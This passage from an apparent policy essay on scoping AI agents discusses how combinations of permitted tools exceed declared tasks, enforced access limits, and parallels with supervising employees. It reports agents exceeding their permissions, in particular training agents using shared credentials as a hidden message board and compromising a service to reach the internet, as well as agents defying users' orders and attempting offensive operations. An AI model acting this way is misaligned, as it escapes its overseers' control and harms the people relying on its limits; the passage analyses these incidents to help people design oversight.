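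Both readings are correct but incomplete. People failed to block actions outside the assigned tasks, and the models took those actions. The human failures matter more for deciding who should pay for the damage, but for a declared class the models' failures matter more, because a buyer who relies on a stated task relies on the model to keep to it.

### Combining permitted actions

An agent can follow every instruction and still do work that nobody listed. Suppose a bookshop lets an agent search the web, write text and run code. The owner intends it to answer questions about books, write descriptions of them and add up sales. An employee asks the agent to plan a summer of guided beach walks. It searches for tide tables, runs a short program to find weekends with low tide in mid-morning, and writes a timetable and a leaflet.

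Planning excursions was not on the owner's list, but every step was a permitted kind of action, so a filter that checked the steps one at a time would have passed them all. The owner could forbid excursions, but the next request might be for a crossword or a wedding seating plan. Removing web search, writing or code would prevent many of these jobs, but the shop needs all three for its own work.

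Let P be the set of permitted actions, and R(P) the set of all tasks that some sequence of those actions can complete. As before, K is the set of tasks the model can do, D is what it actually does in use, and S is the declared scope. If the permissions hold, then

D ⊆ K ∩ R(P).

The permissions keep the agent within its declared scope, S, only if everything the model can do with them, K ∩ R(P), also lies in S. Nobody can check this by going through every sequence of actions, because three kinds of action allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences of ten steps, even before counting the different searches and programs at each step. A better model has a larger K, so the same three permissions let it do more.

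In a real case at OpenAI, agents used a package service as a message board. They had shared credentials for the service so that they could install software. In May, agents in earlier training runs used those credentials to leave and read notes, without exploiting any vulnerability. Together, permission to write to a shared place and permission to read from it let them communicate, which OpenAI had not intended. The agents' later route to the internet depended on a flaw in the service, so it was a broken barrier rather than a combination of permissions.

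Export control also has to deal with harmless parts that can be combined into something sensitive. The Wassenaar list defines some kits by what they produce, such as equipment specially designed to convert a piloted aircraft into a drone. The EU's list has a general note for the reverse case, a controlled component inside an uncontrolled product. If the component is the product's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it, the exporter can't avoid the control by shipping it inside the product.

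These rules work because someone designed the kit for a particular purpose, and an inspector can check its contents against that purpose. A search tool and a program that runs code share no such purpose. They are more like the ordinary servers that buyers linked into clusters. An agent also chooses which tools to combine after delivery, when no exporter is there to classify the combination.

### Stated tasks and enforced permissions

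An operator can instead limit what an agent can access. This limit doesn't depend on how the model interprets its task.

| Enforced limit | What it can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | An agent without a payment tool cannot use one | What it does with its other tools |
| Credentials | It cannot log in to accounts for which it has no key | What it does in the accounts it can open |
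| Network access | It can contact only approved addresses | What it sends to them |
| Spending | It cannot cost more than a fixed sum | What it buys with the money |

Such limits are much easier to declare than a purpose, and an outsider can test them. But they don't restrict what an agent uses its permissions for. An agent allowed to send 20 emails a day could send fraudulent invoices instead of reminders.

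A spending limit can be useful because long attacks take a lot of computation. The quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's simulated network cost about $50, so a $20 limit would have ended it early. The limit has to apply to the whole group of agents, because 1,200 agents that can each spend $20 and share their results have $24,000 between them.

The guarantees also depend on the barriers working. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of two barriers. If the barriers are independent, its chance of passing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If a single flaw opens both, the chance is still one in 100. OpenAI's package service had its own internet access, so the agents gained internet access by compromising it. The company is now building controls so that compromising one service is not enough to reach the internet.

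Tighter limits make agents less useful. A programming agent without internet access cannot look up documentation or install a package that nobody anticipated it would need. OpenAI had allowed package installation, and AISI open internet access, because the agents needed software for their work. OpenAI (2026) accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity" when it first disclosed the incident, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

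Developers cannot attach any of these limits to downloaded weights, because the limits apply to the computers and accounts around the model, which whoever downloads the weights supplies. A careful company can still restrict its own copy. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight model Kimi K3, advises users to impose explicit constraints when an agent must stay within defined boundaries. An attacker can ignore this advice, and British and American government testers found that the model's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Export licences would not help, since the American and Chinese entries exempted published weights.

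### The comparison with employees

Employers manage general-purpose workers without listing everything they can do. An accountant could forge a letter or read a colleague's mail, but nobody asks accountants to declare these abilities. The firm relies on a job description, a supervisor and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Similar controls might seem to be enough for AI agents.

Supervision also helps with agents. A human reviewer stopped the malicious code in AISI's case, and monitoring would probably have exposed OpenAI's agents sooner. But the amount of work is a problem. Wijk and colleagues spent six days and about $400,000 in computing credits on their investigation, and still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

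Liability carries over to agents less well, because a court cannot fine or imprison them. It can hold the company that runs the agent responsible, which gives the company a reason to enforce limits. The EU's "intended purpose" rules similarly put duties on whoever changes a system's use. An employee who is asked to break into another firm has a career to lose and may report the request, but Wijk and colleagues found no agents that tried to alert a human. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same bad decision, whereas an employer would struggle to find 700 employees willing to take part in a break-in.

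TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* relays a Guardian report of nearly 700 cases, collected between October 2025 and March 2026, in which agents acted against their users' direct orders. It also quotes Dan Lahav, a cofounder of Irregular, who calls AI "a new form of insider risk". The cases suggest that the problem extends beyond cybersecurity tests, but its rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents behaved properly.

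Employers control insiders by limiting their access as well as by giving them job descriptions. A bank gives a cashier the key to one drawer, limits the size of withdrawals and requires a second signature for large ones. It may relax these rules after years of good work. An agent's operator could do the same, but the agent's good record is weaker evidence of how it will behave once an update has replaced the underlying model.
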